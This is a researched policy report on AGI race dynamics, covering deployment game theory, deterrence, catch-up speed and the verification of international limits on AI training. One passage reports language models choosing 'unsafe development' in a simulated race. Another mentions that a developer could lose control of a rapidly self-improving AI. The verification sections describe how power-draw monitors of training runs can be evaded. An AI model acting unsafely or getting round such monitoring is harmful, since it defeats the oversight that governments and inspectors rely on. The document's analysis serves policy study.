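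For AGI, let *V* be the value of a system that works safely, *q* the chance that it does, and *D* the damage to each country if it doesn't. Deploying is again worth *qV* − (1 − *q*)*D* − *I*. But Tan assumes that if the country waits, its rival will deploy a system with the same chance of disaster. If the loser gets nothing from a safe system, waiting is worth −(1 − *q*)*D*. The disaster term is the same on both sides and drops out, leaving

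*V* > *I*/*q*.

With the same numbers, the threshold is 2, whether *D* is 10 or 100. Suppose *D* is 10 and a working AGI is worth 8. Deploying has an expected value of 4 − 5 − 1 = −2, so the country expects to be worse off than if nobody had AGI. But waiting for the rival to deploy has an expected value of −5, so the country deploys anyway.

Tan calls the range in which this happens the "suicide region". With a *D* of 10, it covers values of AGI from 2 to 12, and with a *D* of 100, it covers values from 2 to 102. A larger possible disaster makes countries more likely to deploy a system that both would be better off without.

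The result holds only if the rival is certain to deploy. If the rival had only a 50 per cent chance of deploying after the country waited, waiting would prevent the disaster half the time, and *D* would matter again. The table extends the example to different probabilities that the rival deploys.

| Chance that the rival deploys if the country waits | Threshold if *D* is 10 | Threshold if *D* is 100 |
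|---|---|---|
| 0%, as in nuclear deterrence | 12 | 102 |
| 50% | 7 | 52 |
| 90% | 3 | 12 |
| 100%, as in Tan's race | 2 | 2 |

When the possible damage is 100, even a 10 per cent chance that the rival would hold back raises the threshold from 2 to 12. Fear of catastrophe can therefore restrain a country that thinks its rival will probably race, as long as it is not certain.

The rival also has to deploy at the same moment and with the same chance of disaster. Tan assumes that AGI becomes safer the longer developers study it. A rival that took another six months would therefore be less likely to cause a catastrophe, which would be another reason to wait.

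On the other hand, a country that thinks it is more careful than its rival has an extra reason to go first, which Tan calls the "saviour premium". Suppose the country gives its own system a 50 per cent chance of being safe and its rival's only 45 per cent. If *D* is 10, the threshold falls from 2 to 1. If *D* is 100, it falls below zero, and the country would deploy even a worthless system to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one. Both countries can believe that they are the more careful one, and the people most worried about catastrophe may then be in the greatest hurry to deploy.

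Tan expects limited AI disasters to do little to slow the race, because the winner would still take everything. They could slow it somewhat by making countries less confident in their own systems. If *q* fell from 50 to 25 per cent, the threshold for deploying would double from 2 to 4, a small change compared with the damage such a disaster might foreshadow.

Better information has mixed effects in this model. A country that can confirm its rival is years away from AGI can take its time, but one that sees its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system first. *Racing to the Precipice* similarly finds that knowing more about competitors can increase the danger.

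### Giving the other side a share

The suicide region shrinks if the loser gets part of the prize. If the loser gets a share *S* of the value of a safe AGI, the threshold for deploying becomes *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*q*). When *I*/*q* is 2, the threshold is 2 if the loser gets nothing, 4 if it gets a quarter and 10 if it gets 40 per cent. If the countries split the value equally, neither gains by being first.

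The loser's share has to be close to half when the danger is great. A single decision-maker acting for both countries would count the damage to each and wait until AGI was worth 22 when *D* is 10, or 202 when *D* is 100. Competing countries would wait that long only if the loser's share were about 45 per cent in the first case and 49.5 per cent in the second. Tan suggests a treaty to share the gains from AGI. The loser would have to trust the winner to keep to it, and it is disputed whether the loser would have any power left to insist.

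Tan also considers requiring developers to post a large deposit, which they would lose if they deployed AGI without an independent safety certificate. The deposit would have to be twice the damage from a catastrophe to match the interests of both countries. Nobody could afford that for a global disaster, but a smaller deposit would still raise the threshold.

A leader might also share technology during the race, so that a country far behind has no reason to compete. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the winner and nothing to the loser. If the laggard competes, it has a 20 per cent chance of winning, but the haste raises the risk of catastrophe from 5 to 20 per cent, and a catastrophe leaves both with nothing. The expected payoff from a race is then 0.8 × 20 = 16 for the laggard and 0.8 × 80 = 64 for the leader.

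If the leader instead gives the laggard technology worth *z* out of the 100, and the laggard stays out, the leader gets 0.95 × (100 − *z*) and the laggard gets 0.95 × *z*. The laggard accepts if *z* is at least 16.8, and the leader gains if *z* is below 32.6. Both can gain because they avoid a dangerous contest.

But the laggard can use the technology it receives to re-enter the race. If that technology doubled its chance of winning to 40 per cent, competing would be worth 32 to the laggard. The leader would then have to hand over at least 33.7 to keep the laggard out, which is more than the leader would be willing to give.

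### What people did in a simulated race

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) tested how people behave in a short version of the race that Han and colleagues had modelled. Of the 471 people recruited online, 340 completed the experiment. Each participant ran an imaginary company that competed with one other participant's.

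In each round, both players chose at the same time between safe development, which moved them forward one step, and unsafe development, which moved them 1.5 steps. The payoffs per round, in tokens, were those in the long-race table above. A race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20 per cent chance of being the last. Whoever had gone furthest won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

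Only the winner could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything it had earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the share of the winner's choices that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum that the researchers set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent. Under the 60 per cent maximum, a winner that had been unsafe half the time had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

| Maximum risk | Participants analysed | Unsafe choices from round 2 onwards |
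|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Before the experiment, the researchers predicted that people would act more safely under the 90 per cent maximum than under the 60 per cent one. They also predicted that people's general attitude to risk, measured with a choice between gambles, would affect how often they chose unsafe development. The results supported neither prediction.

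The rules may partly explain why the maximum risk made so little difference. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who also always plays safe ties and earns 59 tokens. One unsafe choice is enough to win the whole prize, and even under the 90 per cent maximum it carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback, so its expected value is about 99 tokens. Being unsafe in every round would be worth only about 12. The experiment therefore rewarded an occasional unsafe choice at every level of risk and heavily penalised only frequent ones.

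The higher figure under the 10 per cent maximum is also hard to interpret. The researchers added this version later, and 69 per cent of its participants were from South Africa, compared with 23 per cent in the version with a 60 per cent maximum. After adjusting for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk, the researchers could not distinguish the difference from chance.

Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people were more likely to choose unsafe development if their rival had just done so. For someone who had just played safe in a roughly even race, a rival's unsafe choice multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8. This fits the idea that corner-cutting spreads by imitation or self-defence. However, in a separate analysis that allowed for lasting differences between pairs of players, the link was weaker and narrowly missed statistical significance.

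The evidence about falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just played safe, the one who was behind was more likely to switch to unsafe development, but this result was barely statistically significant and disappeared in one version of the analysis. Among players who had just been unsafe, those who were ahead were estimated to be slightly more likely to be unsafe again. Because the researchers found these patterns after seeing the data, another experiment would need to confirm them.

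The experiment provides little evidence about intermediate payoffs, because the researchers changed only the risk. Two players who stayed safe for nine rounds earned 9 tokens each from the rounds and 50 each from sharing the prize, so the prize far outweighed the round payoffs throughout. Researchers could test whether income along the way speeds up a race by varying the round payoffs while keeping the prize the same. They would also need a disaster that hurts both players, because an AGI catastrophe could harm everyone, and in this experiment the loser was always safe.

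### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues had language models play the same game against copies of themselves (*Humans Are More Diverse*). They compared the models with the earlier human participants and ran no new sessions with people. For each of seven models, they collected records from 60 players, spread across the three levels of risk.

| Player | Unsafe choices in rounds 1 to 5 |
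|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73% to 83% |

The models played very differently from one another, which the averages don't show. Claude Opus 5 was unsafe almost every time when the maximum risk was 10 per cent and almost never when it was 90. Over the same range, Gemini-3-Flash went from 100 per cent unsafe to 54, while GPT-5-nano's behaviour hardly changed. People varied much more among themselves. When Pham and colleagues sorted all the players' moves into 11 common patterns, they found people in all 11 but Claude Opus 5 in only two.

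Neither people nor most of the models behaved as theory predicted. In a simulation where developers copy successful strategies, 99 per cent of choices are unsafe at the lowest risk, 98 per cent at the middle risk and only 2 per cent at the highest. Claude Opus 5 came closest to this sudden drop. People still cut corners more than half the time at the highest risk, which suggests that a real race might continue even after racing stopped benefiting the developers.

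Small changes in the instructions had large effects on the models. Pham and colleagues told five of them how willing their company's executive was to take risks. Changing the description from the most cautious to the boldest raised the rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. The models' results are therefore better evidence of how they follow a prompt than of any settled preference for safety. Human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

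It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested understanding in detail only in a smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but worked out the next state of the race only 22 per cent of the time and the expected payoff 17 per cent. A model can make moves that look sensible without keeping track of who is winning.

Races with three to five players did not show the steady rise in danger with each added player that Han's model predicts. GPT-5-nano was unsafe 16 per cent of the time with three players, 27 per cent with four and 22 per cent with five, and GPT-5.4-nano's rate stayed between 84 and 87 per cent. This is a weak test of the prediction, because each added player also changed the payoffs and made the prompt longer, and there were only ten races for each combination of model, risk and group size.

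### Which assumptions decide the answer

Abraham and colleagues find that restraint is possible if the potential catastrophe is severe enough, while Tan finds that its severity makes no difference. In both models, a country that is sure its rival will accelerate should do the same, however severe the catastrophe would be. But Abraham and colleagues also consider a country that expects its rival to hold back, whereas Tan assumes the race has already begun. So they disagree about whether a country's restraint can still influence its rival. In the moratorium model of May 2026, a pause makes a country's own AI completely safe, so the severity of a catastrophe affects its choice even when its rival races.

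The effect of intermediate payoffs depends on who gets them. Each AI company has good reason to think it will earn more if it alone speeds up, because customers move to the best model. This favours racing if each company chooses only once. But companies can change course and respond to each other, so it also matters whether they would all earn more by slowing down together.

Suppose two companies each have revenue of 10 a year and spend 3 on every new model. Each makes a profit of 1 if both release three models a year, and 4 if both release two. If only one slows down to two, it loses 4 of its revenue to the other, whose profit rises to 5. Both would make more by slowing down together than by racing, and the threat of returning to three models a year could deter either from breaking the agreement. But the agreement would closely resemble a cartel, and competition law might forbid it.

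The conclusion is different if faster progress makes the whole market grow. If the third model raised each company's revenue from 10 to 16, both would make 7 by racing, compared with 4 by slowing down. Neither would have a commercial reason to want restraint, and only the fear of a catastrophe or a government could give them another reason. Investors who expect AI revenue to grow quickly are betting on something like this second case.

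Developers can also spend revenue on moving faster, which neither Han and colleagues nor Abraham and colleagues include. In the RAND example, a country that held back alone had a 30 per cent chance of being first, and mutual restraint was possible if the loss from a catastrophe exceeded 16. If the accelerating country spent its extra income on compute and cut that chance to 10 per cent, the loss would have to exceed 32. Income that a developer pays to shareholders would not have this effect.

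Restraint also depends on when people expect AGI. Someone who thinks it is decades away should expect many rounds of ordinary income, which give rivals time to notice and punish cheating, while someone who expects it within a year or two can count on very few. Intermediate payoffs therefore support restraint least when people think the danger is closest. Cooperation then depends mainly on how much both sides fear a catastrophe and whether each believes the other might stop.

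## Would the first to build AGI stay dominant?

The national case for racing assumes that the first country to build AGI will gain a decisive strategic advantage and keep it. The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum quote, defines such an advantage as enough to achieve "complete world domination". A country could build AGI several months before any other, benefit from the lead and still fall far short of that.

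### How a small lead could become a large one

AI already speeds up AI research, so a small lead could turn into a large one. Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress, combines many benchmarks into one index. The best score on that index has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, a developer seven months behind trails by about 8 points. If automated research made both developers ten times faster, the second would still be seven months behind but would trail by about 82 points. GPT-4, from March 2023, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, are 32 points apart on the index.

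The lead in months could also grow if the leader had more compute to run its AI researchers. A November 2026 report listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7 per cent of the AI computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites rather than two countries, but it fits with Chinese companies' reliance on rented American chips.

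Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such a lead is likely. They imagine AI advancing through numbered levels, each only modestly better than the last. A country might then dominate its rivals only if it reached level 30 while they were still at level 15. Extra compute and data may also bring diminishing gains, which would make catching up with the frontier easier than advancing it.

A rival could also steal the leader's model, because AI companies' security is still too weak to stop a determined effort by a powerful state. Very rapid self-improvement might still create a large lead, but it would also make the developer more likely to lose control of its AI, in which case no country would hold the advantage.

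### What it would take to disarm a nuclear power

A country with an enormous lead in AI would still have to overcome its rivals' nuclear weapons to dominate them. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, James Fearon explains that a nuclear state can destroy its enemy's cities without first defeating its army. North Korea has 7 per cent of the population of the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it quite secure against invasion. It would be no easier to invade if AGI made the American economy many times larger.

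Fearon compares conventional wars between major powers to wrestling matches, which depend on size, strength and skill. Nuclear crises are more like auctions, in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A weaker country can win if it cares more about what is at stake.

To escape this, the winner of an AGI race would have to take away its rival's ability to retaliate. Luisa Rodriguez, introducing an interview with the researchers Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani, lists three ways to do so: destroy the weapons, disable the networks that control them, or shoot down the missiles. Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a country far ahead in AI could combine these methods. The table lists the main methods and their limits. Most of the limits come from Fearon.

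| Task | How it might work | What stands in the way |
|---|---|---|
| Find submarines | Radar satellites spot their wakes, laser satellites see down to about 200 metres, and underwater drones follow them | Wakes show only in some conditions, lasers need clear weather, and submarines could hide in large lakes such as Superior or Baikal |
| Find mobile launchers | The same radar satellites track them | Decoys, and launchers that move unpredictably |
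| Stop the surviving missiles | Tens of thousands of interceptors wait in orbit | Missiles that change course, nuclear torpedoes and smuggled bombs |
| Delay the order to retaliate | Cyberattacks confuse early-warning systems | Networks with no outside connection, and secret codes kept on paper |

An attacker would have to succeed at nearly everything at once. If a country had ten submarines at sea and the attacker had a 95 per cent chance of destroying each one, the chance of destroying all ten would be only about 60 per cent. At 99 per cent each, it would be about 90 per cent. If one submarine survived and launched 100 warheads, a shield that stopped 95 per cent of them would still let five through.

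*Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* concludes that a country with a large technological lead could probably carry out a disarming strike, but could not be certain enough of success to justify the risk. Nobody could rehearse such an attack, so the attacker would not know whether its estimates were right.

People can always imagine a further capability that would defeat each defence, such as AI that brainwashes the officers who control the weapons. Fearon accepts that he has no answer to the brainwashing example. But he points out that nobody could safely trust even their own government with powers like these, so the possibility of developing them is a poor argument for racing.

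### How long it would take to build

Pimpale argues that these tasks have been too expensive rather than physically impossible. If it takes a $10 million interceptor to stop a $1 million missile, a country that relies on interceptors will run out of money first. Pimpale expects AI to do most of the engineering and office work that makes military hardware expensive, which could cut the hardware's cost about tenfold by the mid-2030s.

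But a tenfold cut in cost would only make the interceptor as expensive as the missile. In Pimpale's example of cost-effective defence, the interceptor costs $100,000, which would require a hundredfold cut.

Even a tenfold cut in costs would be hard to achieve. Research, development and administration make up roughly half to 70 per cent of spending at Rocket Lab and Firefly Aerospace, two rocket companies that Pimpale uses as examples. If AI did all of this work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of only two to three. The rest of the saving would have to come from manufacturing and parts. Pimpale thinks parts could get much cheaper too. A star tracker, which tells a satellite which way it is pointing, can cost more than $100,000 even though its physical components may cost only a few thousand.

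The satellites and interceptors would also take years to build and launch. The United States plans to launch the first satellite of its radar constellation in 2028. A rival seven months behind in AI would have the same design tools long before the leader finished building them, and could use those tools to make its own missiles cheaper or harder to find. Pimpale's scenario therefore requires either an AI lead that stays large for years or AI that speeds up construction as much as design.

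Rivals would anticipate much of this. Partly because it worries about American missile defence, Russia is already developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that such defences could not stop. A country that feared losing its deterrent could build more silos and submarines, or try to sabotage the leader's AI projects. Pimpale adds that it might put its missiles on higher alert, which would make an accidental war more likely even if nobody finished a system that could disarm it.

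### If deterrence survives, and if it fails

In the Lawfare article *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) present this uncertainty as a dilemma. If AGI does not disrupt nuclear deterrence, the winner of the race will not rule the world. If AGI does threaten deterrence, everyone is in serious danger, whoever wins.

The danger in the second case comes from what frightened governments might do to keep their deterrent. They could let more people order a launch, so that killing the president would not prevent retaliation. They could build "dead hand" systems that fire automatically unless someone keeps sending a signal to stop them. A weaker state could even threaten to detonate a hidden stockpile on its own territory, which no missile shield could stop, hoping that the fear of a nuclear winter would protect it. These measures would make it easier for an accident or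 a rogue officer to start a nuclear war.

Under the first half of the dilemma, the winner would still gain more than it may seem. Goldstein and Salib point out that American nuclear weapons did not stop Russia from invading Ukraine, because the invasion did not threaten the survival of the United States. A country with AGI might win wars like that one easily. If China got AGI first, the United States could still defend its own territory, but it could not credibly threaten nuclear war over Chinese expansion in the South China Sea. A government that cares about its influence abroad, or about allies such as Taiwan's supporters in the region, would still have a reason to race.

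The prospect of one country being able to disarm the others gives the world a reason to stop racing, but it could push a single government to race, since each would rather be the country that can disarm the rest. Tan's "suicide region" depends on the winner having this ability, because the winner in that model faces no threat of retaliation. The region would shrink if nuclear weapons let the loser keep a large share of what it values.

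### What a leader would do with a year

In *‘Winning’ AI Arms Races*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern asks what the United States would do next if it built AGI a year before China. The news would show other countries that AGI was possible and give them a reason to hurry, so the United States would have about a year to act.

Gwern considers several options for the leader. It could sabotage Chinese AI projects by hacking them on a huge scale, or bomb them with United Nations approval. It could license its AGI to China to buy off the Chinese government. It could also do nothing, and enjoy a year of economic growth above 10 per cent before its rival's AGI arrived. Gwern doubts that supporters of racing have chosen any of these, or that a government would carry out the more drastic ones when an easier stopgap was available. Asking the AGI for a plan would not help if the government had already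 refused to consider any plan that could work.

The history of the atomic bomb supports Gwern's doubts. The United States was the only country with the bomb from 1945 to 1949. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured attacking the Soviet Union before it could catch up, but the government never did. The four-year monopoly was far longer than most estimates of today's lead in AI, yet it did not produce lasting dominance.

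AGI might give its owner options that the atomic bomb did not, especially if it could disable rival projects without killing anyone. Supporters of racing have also proposed uses for a lead that fall short of domination. Leopold Aschenbrenner wanted to use part of a lead for safety work and the rest to bargain with China. Safety work is the more convincing answer to Gwern, because a leader could do it without coercing anyone. But that work would use up the lead without stopping a rival from building AGI.

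### How quickly followers catch up

Between 2023 and the end of 2025, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months on Epoch AI's index. The gap ranged from four to 14 months. In spring 2026 the US government's AI testing centre, CAISI, put a leading Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, about eight months behind the frontier.

Other measures make the race look closer. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), the research firm Bloomberg Intelligence found a performance gap of 6 per cent between US and Chinese AI in June, down from an average of 10 to 15 per cent over the previous year. In October, the state-run newspaper China Daily put the gap at around 3 per cent in *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026).

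These percentages do not measure how long it takes to catch up. When Moonshot released Kimi K2.6 in April 2026, it scored within 5 per cent of the best American models on Epoch AI's index, but Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored higher than Kimi K2.6 five months earlier.

The gap also varies by skill. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 reached the top of a global ranking for coding agents this summer, yet CAISI (2026) judged that it lagged behind the American frontier overall. The gap may be larger in areas with military value. In July, the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's newest model performed well below the best recent models at cyber tasks. These comparisons leave out the stronger models that American companies have not released.

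Part of China's progress comes from American models. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that US agencies accused six Chinese companies of training on these models, though analysts thought greater efficiency also played a part. This matters to a country deciding whether to slow down because, as tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026) argue, the present gap does not show how far behind Chinese developers would be if American ones gave them less to copy. The first to build AGI could make it much harder to imitate by keeping it for its own use.

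On the other hand, the leader would have many followers. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American developers with dozens of strong Chinese ones. Some of the Chinese developers publish open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. In October 2025, Edwards and Emberson found that open models lagged state-of-the-art closed models by an average of three months. Their *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months* (2026) found that the lag had grown slightly. According to Epoch AI, the best open models that can run on a single consumer graphics card trail the frontier by a year or less.

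### When the same ability gets cheaper

Followers also benefit from a rapid fall in the cost of running AI. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026), written for Epoch AI, estimates that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen by about 47 per cent a quarter since 2023, or 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) puts this decline at four times the pace of the fall in DNA sequencing costs and 18 times that of lithium battery costs.

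In their best-known example, the cost fell even faster. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75 per cent on a test of PhD-level science for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did as well for 0.04 cents a question, a fall of more than 700-fold. At the average rate, the cost would have fallen only about 47-fold, so this test is a poor guide to the general trend.

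If the average rate continued, a task that cost $1 billion to run on the first AGI would cost about $77 million a year later and $6 million a year after that. At that rate, high running costs would not keep other countries from using the same ability for long. But these figures cover only the cost of running a model, and a follower would still have to train or steal one.

The leader's costs fall as well. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, thinks open models are less of a threat to the leading companies than they appear, because frontier developers keep making their own systems smarter and cheaper. A leader with more compute could use the savings to run many more copies than its rivals.

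Cheaper AI weakens the first developer to build AGI if the developer's power depends on reaching a fixed ability before anyone else, such as designing a new weapon. It has much less effect if that power depends on staying ahead of rivals, as in a contest between one side's cyberattacks and the other's defences.

### Why organisations may matter more than the lead

A country also has to put its AI to use. Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan argue in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026) that this will take longer than improving the technology. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and to transform society, but think the pace of its effects will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They also see a growing gap between how well AI does on tasks where someone can check the answer and how well it does on open-ended work.

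Fearon makes a similar point about armies. If AGI produced a brilliant design for a swarm of drones, people would still have to build factories, train units and settle thousands of small questions on which they disagreed. He suspects that the country that best reorganises its arms industry will gain most, and that country may not be the first to have AGI. Karl Mueller, in the same collection, thinks China might be happy to let the Americans build AGI first, then copy their work and put it to better use.

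This weakens the case for a sudden victory, though AI companies can change much faster than armies. Claude already writes most of Anthropic's code, and a company can use AI to build its next model without waiting for hospitals or armies to adopt it. A leading country's models could therefore pull far ahead while most of its economy and armed forces stayed much the same. Whether it could turn that lead into power would depend on how much it could achieve without them, for example through cyberattacks.

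If Kapoor and colleagues are right, a government would gain more by preparing its ministries, factories and armed forces to use AI than by speeding up the companies that build it. That advantage might also last longer, because rivals can't steal a well-run arms industry the way they can steal a model.

### How the answers change the incentive to race

The RAND model by Abraham and colleagues can show how much the prospects for mutual restraint depend on what happens to the loser. In the earlier example, accelerating alone raised a country's chance of being first by 20 percentage points, so mutual restraint is possible only if the country's loss from a catastrophe would exceed 20% of the difference in value between coming first and coming second. The values below are invented for illustration, with first place always worth 100.

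| What happens to the country that comes second | Value of coming second | Restraint is possible if a catastrophe costs more than |
|---|---|---|
| The winner disarms it and rules it | −100 | 40 |
| It keeps its deterrent but loses influence abroad | 60 | 8 |
| It catches up within months | 95 | 1 |

Governments will act on their beliefs about these outcomes, right or wrong. Mueller warns that a leader who feared a disarming strike might attack first even if such a strike was technically impossible. Better evidence that submarines and mobile launchers would survive a strike could therefore make a race less urgent, if rival governments believed it. But retired Lieutenant General Shanahan, in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, raises the possibility that AI able to find submarines reliably could destroy a country's confidence in its power to retaliate.

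Companies can profit from a lead without dominating anyone, but they need a better model each time their rivals catch up. Evidence that leads are short therefore gives them more reason to keep racing, even though it weakens a government's case for doing so.

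## Can limits on AI development be checked, and for how long would they hold?

A government will hesitate to limit its own AI developers unless it can check whether its rival is keeping to the same limit. Inspectors would have to confirm that a country's reports are accurate and that the work it reports is within the rules, and also look for unreported work in both known and hidden data centres. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, point out that a cheat will choose the violation that is hardest to catch. If inspectors had a 90 per cent chance of detecting forbidden training in a known data centre but only a 20 per cent chance of finding a hidden one, a careful cheat would use a hidden one and face a 20 per cent chance of being caught.

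### What nuclear inspectors can measure

Countries that have renounced nuclear weapons report how much nuclear material they hold and where, and inspectors then measure it, check the layout of buildings and install cameras. The United States and the Soviet Union relied on satellites at first, but later added inspections and told each other where their nuclear bases were. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) found no known major failure in the strongest systems. In weaker systems, inspectors who concentrated on declared sites repeatedly missed secret ones, and Iraq nearly built a bomb while under inspection.

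Limits on AI are harder to check than limits on nuclear weapons. Fissile material is hard to make, gives off radiation and has few civilian uses outside reactors, whereas an AI chip looks the same whether it is answering customers' questions or training a forbidden model. Nor can anyone tell what a model will do by reading its parameters. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) adds that trained experts can check nuclear measurements against objective standards, while AI has no comparable method for detecting harmful outcomes in advance.

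### Counting chips

Chips are the easiest part of AI development to count, because so few companies can make them. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced ones, three firms produce the fast memory they need, and only ASML in the Netherlands builds the machines that print the finest circuits. Inspectors could record each new chip at the factory and track it to a registered data centre.

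Existing chips are harder to track. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed another 1.12 million to China without naming owners, and the other 3.36 million belong to smaller or unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace much of the remainder, leaving about a million chips unaccounted for. Identifying a chip's owner also does not establish where the chip is.

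A chip register would reveal the location and size of each country's data centres. Companies might object less to this than to inspections of their models, but a government that feared sabotage would be showing its rival which sites to attack.

### Finding hidden data centres

Large data centres are hard to hide because they need so much cooling. One with 10,000 H100 chips draws about 10 megawatts and usually has cooling towers or large chillers that look out of place on a building its size. A site with 1,000 chips can use the same kind of chillers as a hotel or hospital, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container. In one test, software that searched satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Electricity records are also less useful for finding small sites, because millions of ordinary businesses use as much power as a 100-chip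 site.

These figures assume that nobody is trying to hide. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten could not rule out secret sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips.

Some proposed limits are low enough that a small site could exceed them. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would ban training runs of more than 10²⁴ operations. An H100 chip peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so 1,000 of them running at 40 per cent of that speed would reach the limit in about a month, at a site that satellites would probably miss. The treaty would therefore require monitoring of clusters as small as 16 H100s, which inspectors could find only through chip records and informants.

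Informants are useful because AI projects employ many people. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each of 300 people had an independent 1 per cent chance of reporting a violation, the chance of at least one report would be about 95 per cent. For a team of 30, it would be 26 per cent. A government could lower these chances by choosing loyal staff and watching them closely. The chance of a report will also fall as AI takes over more of the research, because a secret project will need fewer people.

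### Recognising a training run

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they need to know what its chips are doing. In a large training run, thousands of chips compute together and then exchange results, repeating this cycle about once a second. Power use rises and falls with the cycle, and a meter on the supply cable can record these changes without relying on the operator's equipment.

*Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) presents a detector that tracks the repeating cycle in power use during training, even when the cycle's speed drifts. It caught at least 96 per cent of undisguised runs. The most effective disguise, which varied the work in each step, avoided detection in up to 73 per cent of five-minute observations, but over a full day the detector still caught at least 87 per cent of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, training with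 this disguise needed 93 to 267 per cent more compute to reach the same result. However, the power data were simulated, and other machinery with a similar power cycle can trigger the detector.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, recorded a real chip's electric current during permitted work, then looked for anything different. His monitor detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among ordinary use, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the method depends on an honest reference recording. Adding 90 seconds of training to the roughly 28 minutes of recording used to set the alarm level made one kind of hidden training undetectable, and the monitor gave no sign that anything was wrong. The test also used only one chip and a very small model.

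A power meter gives much weaker evidence about how much computing took place. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026, *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*) found that a data centre could hide a great deal of work within its total power use, though inspectors can reduce that amount by re-running the declared work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) suggests recording the data that enters and leaves a data centre. Other proposals would make chips keep secure logs of their own activity.

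Re-running a company's work requires its code, its training data and the model itself, which are its most valuable secrets. Baker and colleagues suggest doing this on a small cluster that both countries have secured, which would receive all this information but release little more than a pass or fail. Some chips already have security features meant for such tests, and Britain's AI Security Institute has tried them in a pilot with Anthropic. Baker and colleagues expect that attackers could break the current versions of these features.

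### Checking research

The draft treaty also restricts research into better AI methods, since these can make up for limited compute. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) lists 28 ways to support a ban on such research, some of which would prevent violations rather than detect them.

| Target | Examples | Weaknesses Scher identifies |
|---|---|---|
| Secret projects (8 mechanisms) | Whistleblowers, espionage, interviews, search warrants, sting operations | Research needs few chips and leaves little physical trace; lie detectors are unreliable |
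| Declared companies and researchers (12) | AI review of code, resident auditors, monitoring software, advance approval of research plans | Companies might withhold code or trick the reviewing AI; the effects of research are hard to predict; a skilled cheat can sign false statements |
| Declared chips (5) | Review of training runs, monitoring of requests to models, lists of approved models | Unknown chips escape; users can disguise requests; similar locks on digital media have worked poorly |
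| Spread of dangerous tools (3) | Limits on models that can do AI research, better protection of models and methods | Tests cannot show the most a model could do; company security would probably not stop a capable state |

Scher expects whistleblowers and intelligence services to be the best way to find secret projects, and automated review of code and model use to work best inside declared companies. Legal penalties would help too. He guesses that a ban would cut work on frontier AI to between 1 and 10 per cent of its previous level, but calls the estimate speculative.

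Research on small clusters could still matter. Scher cites a 2025 analysis by Barnett, which found that developers had used less computing power than eight H100s provide to produce about half the new methods in two leading models. No known technique could reliably find every cluster that small. But many ideas that succeed in small experiments fail in larger ones, so a developer evading the limits would eventually want a bigger cluster. Scher therefore recommends checking training runs in known data centres for unfamiliar methods. With those checks, a developer could still work on an idea in secret but would have trouble using it on the largest clusters.

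These checks would give inspectors great power over researchers. Software that searches scientists' computers for forbidden work could also expose trade secrets or help a government suppress its critics.

### Why partially working systems make cheating easier

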